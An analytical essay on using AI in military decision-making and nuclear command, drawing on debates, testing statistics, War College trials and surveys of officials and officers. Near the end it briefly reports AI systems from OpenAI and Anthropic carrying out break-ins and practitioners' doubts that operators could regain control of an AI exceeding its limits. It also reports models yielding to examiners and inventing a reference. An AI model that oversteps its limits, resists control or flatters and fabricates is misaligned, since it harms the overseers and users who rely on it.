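In CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (transcript, 2025), held on 24 January 2025, two specialists argued over whether the United States should rely more on AI to enhance decision-making in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official and congressional staffer who had also worked for the defence technology company Anduril, spoke in favour and admitted to exaggerating a little for the occasion. Paul Scharre of CNAS, a former Army Ranger who had led the Pentagon group that drafted its policy on autonomy in weapons, spoke against.

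Mineiro argued that AI is already part of nuclear command, control and communications. Engineers use it to design the chips in these systems, and missile-warning systems use it to process signals and make the data usable. Mineiro also argued that AI could give the president more time to think. An intercontinental missile leaves about 25 to 30 minutes for a response, so if software can work out its flight path faster, the president has longer to consider the consequences. AI could also improve the models and exercises that planners use to prepare for a crisis. Mineiro opposed letting AI release weapons without human oversight, and later added that it should not draw up the response to an attack either.

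Scharre replied that having a human in the loop does not ensure that the human is in control. In 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The batteries' operators were nominally in control, but they did not understand the system. Software that is right 80 or 90 percent of the time might be good enough for reading X-rays, but not for nuclear command, which cannot tolerate failures.

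Scharre's main objection was the lack of real wartime data. A system trained without it might work well through years of peace, win its crew's trust, and then fail in the first real crisis. Self-driving cars improve because companies can test them on the same roads where they will operate, and because society tolerates some accidents. Neither is possible with nuclear war. Scharre welcomed anything that gave leaders more time, but doubted AI would do so if they did not know whether to believe it, since an early warning that nobody trusts may only add to the confusion.

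Part of this case is out of date. Scharre called AI systems "terrible at adapting to novelty", but models have become far more capable since January 2025. The point about data still holds, because there is no record of nuclear attacks against which to check even a better model's warnings.

By the end of the debate, Scharre and Mineiro disagreed less than the motion suggested. Both wanted a human to decide on any launch. Scharre did not object to AI that designs chips, lands aircraft or identifies a mobile missile launcher in an image. In the opening remarks, Scharre had cited a 2007 incident in which the Air Force flew six nuclear missiles across the country and nobody noticed for 36 hours that they were missing. When the discussant, Chris Andrews, suggested that an automated alert would have helped, Scharre accepted that such simple checks could make nuclear weapons safer. Mineiro acknowledged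 the risks of biased training data and agreed that AI becomes less suitable as the decision to strike approaches.

They still disagreed about the information that reaches the president during an attack, but they were partly talking about different systems. Mineiro kept returning to flight paths, which obey physical laws and which engineers can check against test launches. Scharre's example of a "terrible application" was software that predicts a surprise attack, which requires predicting what a government will do. A person could consistently accept AI for analyzing flight paths while rejecting it for predicting surprise attacks.

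Heather Williams, the moderator, asked Mineiro whether investigators could always trace who was ultimately responsible if AI had contributed to a decision and something went wrong. "No. You would not," Mineiro said. So even the advocate of more AI thought that a president could keep full authority over a launch and investigators might still be unable to establish who was responsible for the information behind it.

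### The price of distrust

Early in the American Civil War, breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature weapons, but leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loaders, which their soldiers knew. Research suggests that the delay in adopting the newer rifles hurt the Union Army's performance. Horowitz uses this to illustrate a "trust gap", in which a technology works better than its users believe. Survey research from about a decade ago suggested that soldiers calling for air support had the same habit, preferring crewed aircraft to drones even when the two had identical capabilities.

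Suppose a headquarters has to identify 1,000 vehicles a week, and its analysts are right 90% of the time while its software is right 95%. Officers who ignore the software accept 100 errors a week instead of 50. Some of those errors could be ambulances mistaken for ammunition trucks. A commander who rejects the software out of caution is then choosing the more dangerous course, and may also lose to a faster opponent.

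Whether the commander should switch also depends on which errors the software and the analysts make. If the software's 50 errors include labeling most of the nuclear launchers as ordinary artillery, the analysts' 100 scattered errors may be safer. Union generals could have settled their doubts about the new rifles by firing them on a range. A headquarters can run a similar test on software that identifies vehicles, but nobody can do so with a warning of nuclear attack. Horowitz allows that a little too much distrust may be useful there, because it makes people less likely to believe a false alarm.

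In a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, the US Department of War (2026) told its senior commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum does not define "alignment", which AI researchers use to mean that a system does what people intend. It describes military AI as a race and calls for the newest commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. Officials must report monthly on how quickly they deploy AI in seven lead projects, including Agent Network, and military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding.

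The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that a later strategy, covering warships and Marine Corps units, makes the same trade-off between risks.

There is a serious argument for fearing delay. If a rival's forces can find and strike targets in minutes, an army that spends two years certifying each model may lose a war because its software, though safe, is out of date. But the fear of falling behind can be exaggerated. Between 1908 and 1912, Germany launched 17 capital ships to Britain's 29, and it still fought the Royal Navy to a draw at Jutland in 1916. AI Frontiers uses this example to argue that leaders now treat second place in AI as total defeat, a view that earlier arms races do not support. The same commentary argues that leaders can be trusted to keep control of nuclear weapons, but that the AI race makes war more likely.

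The memorandum is also hard to reconcile with the claim that uncertainty makes armed forces careful. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the memorandum measures success by the rate of adoption and not by reliability or performance. This is a little unfair, because the Department of War also asks for measures of AI's effect on missions. But the memorandum calls for eliminating "blockers" in several areas, including test and evaluation, and creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. This could mean faster tests or fewer of them. The public text does not mention nuclear weapons, so it does not contradict Cotton's promises about them. For everything else, it ranks the risk of delay above the risk of misbehaving software without estimating either. Estimating the software risk requires the kind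 of testing that the board may be able to waive.

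## The case that nobody yet knows how much AI is safe

On this third view, nobody has measured how much trust many military AI systems deserve, so it is too early to argue about whether generals trust AI too much or too little. Even if the Pentagon waived none of its tests, it could not give leaders some of the numbers they need. Most of the fault lies with the institutions that buy and test the software, but leaders are still responsible for asking what has been measured before they approve it.

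### Judging whether a system fits a task

*AI for Military Decision-Making*, by Emelia Probasco, Helen Toner and colleagues (2025), offers commanders a three-part framework for deciding whether to use a particular decision-support system. Scope covers what the system is for and whether testers tried it under the conditions at hand. Data covers whether the training data support the system's conclusions. Human-machine interaction covers how well people and the software perform together, since an accurate model is little help to an officer who misreads its output.

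Software that spots vehicles in images does fairly well on all three. It has one narrow job, and the main danger is that conditions change. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model trained to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston. It would not necessarily work in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. But a headquarters can test its software in a new landscape by photographing its own vehicles there and counting how many the software misses. Enemy camouflage is harder to reproduce, and adversaries hide their rarest equipment most carefully, so this test is less reliable for nuclear launchers than for trucks. An analyst with enough time can also check the software's results against the image.

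The history of the Maven Smart System fits this favourable verdict. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps first tried the system in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). By 2022 the corps had made the system central to its targeting. Soldiers could see many of the system's mistakes, so developers could correct them.

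Predicting a rival leader's next move does badly on all three. Some of the uncertainty about a leader's choice may remain however much data analysts have, just as someone can toss a coin until they are almost certain that the chance of heads is 50% and still not know how the next toss will land. Data are also scarce. Analysts can only infer a leader's thoughts from words and actions, and even for uprisings they have hundreds of past cases at most. Meteorologists have dense measurements and well-understood physics, yet they can forecast the weather reliably only about a week ahead. Human-machine interaction is a problem too, because language models sometimes invent a justification that suits what the user expects. Research that Probasco and colleagues cite found that such explanations make people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation.

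Commanders can still ask the question under the framework. Analysts have adequately validated few combat models that go beyond physics, but staffs still find such models helpful for structuring a decision and challenging assumptions. In the border dispute, a model that listed five ways the neighbour might respond could be useful even if its probabilities were meaningless. The framework specifies what a commander should ask, but not how many errors are too many or how much testing would reveal them.

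### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and a tester runs *n* trials. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures at all is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

The tester wants a bad system to have little chance of passing. The usual standard, 95% confidence, means that a system with a failure rate of *p* would get through the test at most one time in 20. Setting the expression above to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

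*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

Common AI tests fall well short of this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to eight sets of prompts that researchers use to provoke harmful answers. The largest has 2,100 prompts, so a perfect score would show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 700. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would get a perfect score on a 313-prompt set 73% of the time.

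A good system can also fail the test by bad luck. If the true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, the system has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. After a single failure, the tester could claim only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 6,300, rather than 1 in 10,000. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) considers a system whose failure rate is also half the permitted level, and recommends planning the test to limit both wrong passes and wrong rejections. A test that gave such a system an 80% chance of passing, and a system at the permitted level only a 5% chance, would take roughly 200,000 trials.

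The trials must also be independent and realistic. Thirty thousand frames from one drone flight share the same light, dust and vehicles, so they count as far fewer than 30,000 independent trials. Testers can correct for some unrealistic conditions by weighting each condition by how common it will be in use. For example, the detector from the first section is wrong 5% of the time on clear days and 30% of the time in fog. If 90% of the test images come from clear days, its measured error rate is 7.5%. In a region where half the days are foggy, it would be wrong 17.5% of the time. Testers can easily make this correction if they know how often fog occurs there, but nobody knows how often the next crisis will involve jamming, decoys or an unfamiliar missile.

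Testing can show only part of how safe an AI warning system is. Engineers could run one silently beside the existing system, checking real sensor data every hour, and collect 30,000 checks in about three and a half years. If it raised no false alarms, that would be useful evidence about peacetime. But the test would provide little evidence about false alarms in a crisis, and none about how often the system would miss a real attack. Even the target of 1 false alarm in 10,000 checks may be too lax, since at one check an hour it permits nearly one a year.

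Drug regulators already require this kind of reasoning. If no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect, the company uses the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on the risk, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains, and keeps watching for the effect after the drug goes on sale. Policymakers have paid less attention to software that advises commanders. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the AI policy think tank IAPS, attributes this to a mistaken presumption that such software leaves human judgement intact.

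### Why crises and simulations cannot fill the gap

Real crises cannot supply the missing trials. At one a week, 30,000 crises would take 577 years, and they differ too much to count as repetitions of one experiment. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026), in *Integrators at war*, examine the use of AI in decisions about whether to go to war. A war involves many decisions to fire but only one to begin it, usually against a new enemy. Developers therefore have few past cases to learn from, and those may mislead them.

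Even after a crisis, leaders may not know whether an AI's advice was right. Müller and colleagues contrast this with codes, whose failures can come to light when an enemy acts on what it has read. Japan's reuse of codewords in 1942 helped American codebreakers uncover its plan to attack Midway, where Japan suffered an obvious defeat. But if a government strikes first because its software classified troop movements as preparation for an attack, nobody can observe whether the attack would have come. Testers therefore couldn't tell how often the software was right, even from a long record of such decisions.

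Simulation can replace some of the missing trials. Engineers understand how missiles, tanks and ships move, and they can check a simulated flight path against a test launch, but they have no comparable way to check a simulated prime minister's decisions. Simulated crises show how the software would perform in real ones only if the simulation's assumptions about people are correct, and running a million of them doesn't test those assumptions. Simulations are better at finding faults than at ruling them out, because one plausible scenario in which the software gives disastrous advice reveals a fault, however many others it handles well.

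Wargames bring in real people but are slow. US Strategic Command's Power Wargame series, which takes up difficult strategic questions, had reached only its sixth game by March 2026, according to USSTRATCOM's *Sixth iteration of Power Wargame provides strategic insights for leaders* (2026). That game examined ways to de-escalate an international crisis. These games were not tests of an AI adviser. If they had been, six successes out of six would show only that its failure rate was below 39%. (With so few trials, the exact formula gives a lower limit than 3/*n*.)

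Leaders want to use AI to reduce their uncertainty about the battlefield and the adversary. But according to an earlier CSET report, relying on AI adds uncertainty about how likely it is to fail and what would happen if it did.

### What leaders never hear from developers

Some of the missing knowledge exists, but the people who have it are not present when leaders decide. Müller and colleagues divide the people around a system into three groups. Developers build the system, users include ministers and generals, and integrators fit the software into the organisation and teach people to use it. Developers often know little about international politics and users often have little technical training, while integrators have to understand both subjects.

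The fog-prone detector shows how information can disappear between developers and leaders. The developers know how much less accurate the detector is in fog. The integrators display a single confidence score because their users want a simple screen. An analyst sees a high score and writes "probable missile launchers", which becomes "missile launchers" in the prime minister's briefing. Nobody has lied, but the warning about fog has been lost as each person made the message easier to read.

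The wish for simplicity in this example is realistic. When the US military tried out an AI planning aid in 2003, users kept asking for one simple way to enter a statement and avoided the richer but more complicated method. Leaders are also hard to include in tests. A company can show two versions of a screen to thousands of customers, but only a few people in a country decide on war, and they change with elections. Leaders can also overrule an integrator who raises a problem, or dismiss one who works as an outside consultant.

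A tool can work as designed and still fail in use. In 2025 senior US officials discussed an imminent operation in Yemen in a group chat on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and accidentally included a journalist. The encryption worked, but one official's phone had stored the wrong number after an automatic suggestion, and nobody had checked it. Müller and colleagues think well-trained integrators would have spotted the risk, though that is easy to say in hindsight.

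In the 2025 preprint of the same study, Müller and colleagues rated the three groups on ten aspects of responsible use. They judged users weak at understanding what the software's outputs mean, acting on them appropriately, and seeing what problem the software is solving. They judged developers weak at understanding the system's purpose and politics, and knowing whether anyone could prove its outputs wrong. The two groups' weaknesses did not overlap. The ratings are based on the researchers' experience of working with technical experts, not on tests of generals or ministers. They are a plausible guide to where knowledge gets lost, but they do not show how often this happens.

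### The War College trials

The US Army War College, which educates senior officers, has run some of the few public trials of language models on staff work. In a week-long wargame in May 2025, its researchers used Donovan, a system sold by Scale AI, on a classified network. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, report that it guessed at quantities such as movement times instead of calculating them. It also reasoned poorly about geography and could not retain earlier rounds of planning without help. The contract paid for licences but not for further development, so Scale AI did not fix these faults, and the War College had no other way to get them fixed. Practitioners also complain about this dependence on vendors.

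On 18 July a team in another game asked Donovan, now running OpenAI's GPT-4o, for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed this half an hour into the game, yet one of them still deferred to Donovan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The mistake nearly lost them the game, according to Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*. In an exercise earlier that month, students responding to a Chinese cyberattack proposed a much less aggressive policy than the model first suggested, but neither they nor the model brought up Taiwan.

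Wilcox and Metcalf's evidence, which they themselves call anecdotal, is too weak to support their conclusion that such models cannot, by their nature, reason about situations without precedent. The students missed Taiwan too, nobody had mentioned it in the scenario, and the model was more than a year old. The evidence does show that a staff can adopt a plausible but unworkable plan before anyone has checked whether the resources exist.

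Newer models did better on a different test. In February and March 2026, three faculty panels gave the War College's oral examination to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Students take this exam after their core courses, and it tests strategic thinking, communication and the ability to combine ideas from across the curriculum. Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026) report in *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* that all four models passed without access to the course materials. Claude averaged an A and the others a B+. Six of the eight examiners rated the models' overall performance average or better compared with graduating students.

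The examiners knew they were grading AI, which may have affected their marks. They also found faults that matter for staff work. The models tended to give way when an examiner challenged them, and an adviser that does this is of little use to a general with a bad plan. Their answers got worse as the session went on, and ChatGPT invented a reference to the college's curriculum, which it had never seen. If each panel counts as one trial, three passes out of three are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%. The exam also tests knowledge of strategy rather than the ability to make plans that work against an enemy, which is what a staff needs.

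In a more encouraging wargame at the Army's Command and General Staff College in November 2025, AI helped novice planners do more work and apply doctrine more deeply (Small Wars Journal, 2026). *The US Army War College Tested Four AI Systems* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) adds that participants with AI identified substantially more risks, but people still had to catch the AI's fabrications and planning errors.

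These results are hard to combine because the trials used different models, tasks and measures of success. *Agentic Warfare*, a paper by Donovan's vendor, Scale AI, acknowledges that promising pilots yield "too little comparative evidence" to guide doctrine and procurement. The paper calls for more experiments, from which Scale AI would presumably profit.

### "AI in NC3" covers very different tasks

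The same shortage of evidence matters far more in some parts of nuclear command than in others. Shanahan distinguishes nuclear command and control (NC2), the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, from NC3, the means of control. US doctrine divides NC2 into five functions. The table gives one possible use of AI for each, as an illustration.

| Function | Possible use of AI | What testers can check | If the AI is wrong |
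|---|---|---|---|
| Force management | Predict which missile parts will wear out | Past maintenance records | A technician can inspect the part |
| Planning | Draft strike options | Range and timing, but not the enemy's response | Staff can correct the plan, if they have time |
| Situation monitoring | Pick out missile launches in satellite data | Test launches, but not a real attack | The president may have minutes to find the mistake |
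| Decision-making | Summarise the evidence for the president | Whether it matches the reports, but not whether the advice is wise | The president may act on a false picture |
| Force direction | Pass on and authenticate an order | Message handling, in drills | A valid order may not arrive, or a false one may |

A task can be easy to test and still be dangerous. Engineers can rehearse the transmission of an order thousands of times, but one failure could be catastrophic. A tool's risk also depends on how much time its users have. Shanahan notes that leaders might have only minutes if they plan to launch before incoming missiles land, but days or weeks in other scenarios. An AI summary is far more dangerous when nobody has time to check it against the original reports.

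Shanahan sees clear value and little risk in using AI for warhead design, weapon safety and scientific research. Automated launch is the gravest danger, but it is well understood and relatively easy to forbid. AI's influence outside the formal nuclear system is harder to control. A language model might summarise a report about conventional forces, an analyst might use the summary in a wider assessment, and nuclear planners might rely on that assessment without knowing that AI was involved. Shanahan therefore wants national security leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear options.

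Experts disagree partly because they use the term "AI" loosely. In the CSIS debate, Sarah Mineiro counted the AI used in chip design and signal processing as already part of NC3. Eight months later, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. They may have had different kinds of software in mind, and a leader who asks whether AI in NC3 is safe could hear either account.

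Testing each system separately would not be enough. Suppose a president's picture of an attack depends on 100 systems, each fails once in 10,000 uses, and any one failure makes the picture wrong. If the failures are independent, the picture will be wrong about once in 100 uses. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, although they do not all contribute to one picture and many errors would be harmless. In a real network, an error in one system can also cause errors in others. Shanahan says that no current model or simulation can capture the whole enterprise during a real crisis, and that exercises and wargames are essential but insufficient.

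### Commanders have always used imperfect tools

Commanders could reply that war has never offered them properly tested advice. In the sixth century BCE, according to Herodotus, an oracle told King Croesus that if he attacked Persia, he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and destroyed his own. Modern advisers are better, but no government tests a general in 30,000 wars before appointing one. Armies also adopted tanks and aircraft before they knew how to use them. Commanders at first kept tanks with infantry on foot, while some theorists expected tanks to make infantry largely obsolete. Wilcox and Pfaff recount how armed forces found better uses for both tanks and aircraft through experience and experiment.

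The reply is right that AI should not have to be perfect. For many tasks, a commander only needs to know whether it does better than the people or tools it would replace, and this takes far fewer trials. If a headquarters gave about 435 images to software that is right 95% of the time, and the same number to analysts who are right 90% of the time, it would have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

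Experience can also replace advance testing when mistakes are found quickly and do limited harm. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose using AI to plan ammunition deliveries to artillery units and to shorten the 72 hours that US forces take to plan a day's air missions. Staff could compare a delivery plan with what arrived and correct the next one. The main obstacle is that units keep much of the necessary data in their own slides and spreadsheets, so a headquarters may lack the records to run the software, let alone test it.

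The comparison with human advisers fails for two reasons. A software model may repeat the same mistake in every headquarters that uses it, whereas officers make different mistakes from one another. A model also changes more often, so test results for an old one may not apply to its replacement, while a commander can learn over several years which officers' judgement to trust. The January 2026 memorandum allows 30 days to field a new commercial model. Running 30,000 trials in that time would mean 1,000 a day, which is feasible for images but not for wargames.

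The comparison with tanks fails for nuclear warning because a government may not get a second chance after retaliating against an attack that never happened, while an army that misuses its tanks can lose a battle and change its methods. Leaders therefore have to set limits before they have enough evidence to know where the limits belong. Armed forces have done this before. The US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a gun that defends ships at short range, can fire without a human decision, but crews switch on that mode only under strict conditions. Probasco and colleagues recommend similar rules for decision-support systems. Commanders would specify when and where staff may use one, and withdraw it when conditions change. They also want units to document errors as they do other mishaps, which would slowly build the record that testers now lack.

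## What surveys say about leaders' understanding

Leaders who have to set limits on AI before the evidence is available should at least know which evidence is missing. Recent surveys of senior officers and officials are useful for learning what they fear, what they want from AI and what they think of one another's understanding of it, but much less useful for finding out what they know.

### A survey of 111 American practitioners

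The most detailed survey is one that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues ran for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. They sent 350 invitations and collected answers from 30 April to 15 July 2026. IST offered each of the 111 participants $150 to answer more than 70 questions, which it expected to take 30 to 50 minutes. Sixteen of them answered in an interview, where people may give more socially acceptable answers than they would alone at a screen.

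About 87% of the respondents were serving or had served in government, for a median of ten years, and nearly a quarter of that group had served 20 years or more. Of those with government experience, 47% had worked at the Defense Department, 36% at the State Department and 33% in the Executive Office of the President, which includes the National Security Council staff. Some were retired generals or former under secretaries, the kind of people who approve systems like Maven. But IST published pooled figures, so the generals' answers can't be separated from those of academics, technologists and officials with only a few years' service.

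The participants were also unusually interested in AI. More than 93% had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% worked on AI's risks and opportunities as part of their job. IST recruited them through professional networks and asked them to suggest others. All were based in the United States. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, funded the survey. In October 2025 it published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Nothing suggests that the funder altered the answers, but people who already worried about AI may have been more willing to spend 50 minutes answering questions about it.

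In their foreword to the report by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, Reiner and Shanahan write that IST chose the sample size to keep the group "not overly biased in either direction". But a larger sample reduces only random error, not bias in who replies. If people worried about AI are more likely to reply, a thousand replies will be as skewed as a hundred. The methods chapter does warn that the sample may overrepresent people who see AI as an important policy issue.

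The foreword also overstates how many respondents put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. It reports a majority, but the 61% figure covers only the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions. That is 34 of the 111 respondents, and nine of the 34 put the risk in the same range as their limit, not above it.

### What practitioners think their leaders misunderstand

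IST asked respondents to describe the most significant gap in the national security community's understanding of AI. Tkeshelashvili et al. report that respondents complained most often about speed, saying that their colleagues assume they have more time than they do. One respondent wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still."

Respondents also complained more directly about leaders, citing a "lack of technical expertise among senior officials" that they thought made the government dependent on industry. An official who cannot assess a system has to rely on what the company selling it says, and several respondents feared that companies would use this dependence to shape policy in their own interest. The Army War College had the same problem on a small scale with Donovan, whose faults only the vendor could fix. Some respondents bluntly criticized the companies' models, and one wrote that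 they "fail drastically in NatSec settings today".

The government cannot easily check such claims for itself. Respondents described years of underinvestment in test and evaluation, and said there is no reliable way to measure what the newest models can do. Yet when IST asked them to rate ways of preventing an AI catastrophe, testing came first, with 74% giving it four or five points out of five. Their answers about testing support the view that nobody yet knows how much AI is safe, and the respondents blame institutions more than individuals.

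Respondents disagreed about which way leaders err. One wrote that the community "simultaneously overestimates its capabilities in some areas" and underestimates them in others. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues pair this with a second comment, that leaders overestimate what AI can do now and soon, and underestimate how hard it is to fit language models into military equipment. A leader who makes either of the errors in the second comment expects too much of AI. The respondents who complained about speed meant that leaders expect too little. A third view, from another respondent, was that the leadership "has focused too much on the risk".

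Some of these criticisms can be true at the same time. A general might trust today's model with a task nobody has tested it on, and also assume that next year's model will be much the same. The first error could cause a bad decision now, and the second could produce a five-year plan that is soon out of date. Briefings that only warn about AI's faults would correct the first error but might make the second worse.

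One respondent also objected that the community treats AI as a tool to acquire rather than as "a strategic environment that reshapes deterrence ...". This complaint is vaguer than the others, but it points to a real risk. A leader could judge every American purchase correctly and still miss that a rival's purchases had shortened the time to decide in a crisis.

The survey also gives some support to the view that the armed forces are too cautious. When IST asked what would help or hinder the military's adoption of AI, respondents most often mentioned whether it has people who understand the technology. In roughly a quarter of the answers about obstacles, respondents blamed slow procurement. A large group blamed the culture, which one respondent said "confuses caution with control". An officer whose career would suffer from one failed programme has little reason to try a new tool, even if they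 understand it well. Outsiders can therefore mistake either reluctance or enthusiasm for ignorance.

Respondents had worked beside the people they criticised, so their complaints are better informed than an outsider's would be, but they do not measure how much leaders understand. Many cardiologists, asked what the public fails to understand about health, would name heart disease. They may well be right, but their answers would not show how much the public knows. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that "many" respondents raised the lack of expertise, but do not give a number. They used language models to help find the themes in the open answers, then read all the answers themselves to check the result.

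The IST survey also had no correct answers to compare responses with. It asked respondents how familiar they were with advanced AI concepts but did not test their knowledge. Reiner and Shanahan's conclusion that practitioners have largely judged AI's dangers correctly is therefore their own expert opinion, which the survey could not have disproved.

One part of the questionnaire was also a small, accidental test of how respondents handled probabilities. IST asked for the dates by which they gave very advanced AI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. The dates have to come in that order, because the chance that something has already happened cannot fall over time. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, two people gave them in exactly the reverse order, which was probably a slip, and another 17 gave dates that fitted neither order. That is about one respondent in six. A confusing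 layout or fatigue may explain much of it. Still, these were professionals who had chosen to answer questions about AI and were not facing an emergency, and the probabilities in a missile warning are harder to work out.

### Command, escalation and nuclear weapons

When IST asked about military uses, 62% of the practitioners surveyed put AI that speeds up decisions beyond what human command can handle among their top three concerns, making it the top-ranked concern overall. System failures that set off an unintended escalation, a separate option, ranked below fully autonomous weapons and the loss of American technological superiority. But faster decisions make such failures much harder to catch.

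The same people also complained that institutions are too slow, and 59% named speed of response as one of the most significant gaps in defending against AI threats. Both complaints can be fair, because repairing a network within hours is different from approving a strike within seconds. A leader who hears only that the institution is slow might speed up strike approvals instead of network repairs. The respondents were not hostile to military AI in general. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found that 61% saw intelligence analysis and the prediction of threats as one of its main opportunities, and only 2% saw no significant opportunities.

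Fifty-four percent of respondents expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7% expected it to lower the risk. Another 27% were unsure, and most of the remaining 12% thought the effect would depend on factors such as how each side used AI and which side was ahead.

The survey is fairly reliable evidence that more people in IST's network expected AI to raise the risk than to lower it, but not of how many more. The 54% who expected a higher risk were 60 people. Suppose that only 40% of the 350 people IST invited, or 140, held that opinion. If 43% of them replied, but only 24% of everyone else did, the survey would still have found 54%. A moderate difference in willingness to answer could therefore turn a minority into a majority. It could not easily reverse the order of the two opinions, though, because only about eight people expected AI to lower the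 risk. For the two opinions to have been equally common among those invited, the pessimists would have had to be seven or eight times as likely to reply.

The question also didn't specify the kind of escalation, so someone who thinks AI will tempt one side to attack on purpose could give the same answer as someone who fears a false alarm. When respondents were asked more broadly how AI will reshape conflict, the most common answer was "unsure", at 32%.

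The answers about nuclear weapons address unintended escalation more directly, but only 42 people chose to complete that part. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that 50% (21 people) were concerned about bringing current and near-term AI into NC3, 21% (nine) were positive, and 29% (12) were neutral or had mixed views. Even if IST had picked the 42 at random, the 50% would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

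A single answer about "AI in NC3" is hard to interpret anyway, because the label covers such different tasks. IST also asked how far respondents would trust current AI with particular functions in a nuclear crisis. They had some trust in it for protective functions and very little for command authority. This is more reassuring than the headline figure because respondents distinguished between tasks. Across the whole survey, 96% supported leaving nuclear use to humans, but this is less informative because few of the risks discussed so far involve a machine that gives the order.

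When respondents ranked the risks that AI poses to nuclear weapons systems, 62% put erroneous or ambiguous recommendations in their top three, 62% included automation bias under time pressure, and 52% included the difficulty of seeing how a system reached its output. In the open answers, respondents feared nuclear use by accident more than a deliberate attack. One described a false warning that speeds up decisions in a crisis and contributes to a nuclear exchange. Another named "overconfidence among leaders" who use AI to predict an adversary's response, the mistake the prime minister makes in the border dispute. Others worried, as Horowitz does, that weaker nuclear states might automate retaliation.

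The specialists read the same papers and attend the same workshops, so their shared fears are weaker evidence than if they had reached them independently. Their agreement does show that the danger is well known among people who advise leaders. Almost none of the specialists thought the US government was prepared to manage AI in nuclear systems.

The survey closed just before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, in late July, the break-ins by their systems. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that none of the 42 people who completed the cybersecurity section was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI that exceeded its limits in cyberspace, and 48% thought regaining control depended entirely on how the system was built. A survey today might well find more pessimism, but that would reflect widely read news rather than a better understanding of the systems respondents' own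 forces use.

### Officers in Finland and Britain

Asking officers about their own views avoids hearsay. *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* (Turunen and Keinonen, 2026) surveyed students on Finland's General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025. Of those invited, 69% replied (134 officers), compared with 32% for IST's survey. They came from every branch of the Finnish Defence Forces and from the Border Guard, and typically had ten to fifteen years of service. These officers do not yet run the armed forces, though some of them will.

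The officers rated their agreement with six statements, three of them about AI, on a five-point scale, and about 68% added comments. The first of the AI statements was that advanced AI could independently manage precisely defined and limited operations, including giving orders to soldiers. Many officers replied that AI should not make decisions that affect human lives, and that a person must be accountable for lethal force. Some made an exception for orders with practically no alternative, which they thought AI could give as well as a human.

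The second statement would have limited AI to routine data collection and monitoring. Several officers called this limit harmful and said it would deliberately weaken their own forces. By autumn 2025, opinion had moved clearly towards using AI as widely as possible, and officers argued that restraint would only give the adversary the advantage. Turunen and Keinonen conclude that military necessity strongly guided the officers' attitudes, as one would expect in a small country that borders Russia. But the two courses had different students, so the results don't show how many officers changed their minds.

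The third statement, about whether officers could rely directly on an AI-generated picture of the battlefield, comes closest to a question about calibrated trust. Many officers said they could if the system had been tested enough, had proved reliable in practice and worked in a way they could understand. Others thought AI might already make fewer mistakes than a single human, or said they would trust it later but not yet.

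These are sensible conditions, and an officer who applied them would avoid most of the errors described so far. But Turunen and Keinonen did not ask how much testing would be enough. An officer who answered "only if someone has tested it" might still accept 300 trials in good weather. The officers might also have been more cautious in practice, because the questions told them to assume that the law allowed each use and that other NATO members had approved something similar. Keinonen teaches at the university that runs the officers' course, so some of them may have written what they thought an instructor wanted to read.

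Turunen and Keinonen summarise the officers as wanting a human "on the loop", but describe some of the comments as "human in the loop" thinking. A system with a human in the loop waits for approval, while one with a human on the loop acts by itself as someone watches and steps in if necessary. An officer who approves of human involvement without saying which kind leaves open the main question of whether the system may act without approval. The difference is especially important if the person watching has only seconds to step in.

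The British evidence is thinner than it first appears. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) cites a study of senior officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College as showing what shapes their attitudes to AI at every level of war. But the stated subject of that study, *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere* (Miron, Sattler and colleagues, 2025), is the ethics of using science or technology, such as drugs that keep soldiers awake, to push people's physical or mental performance beyond its normal limits. Officers may well apply similar principles to AI, such as necessity and accountability, but their views on human augmentation are poor evidence of whether they know when a targeting model fails.

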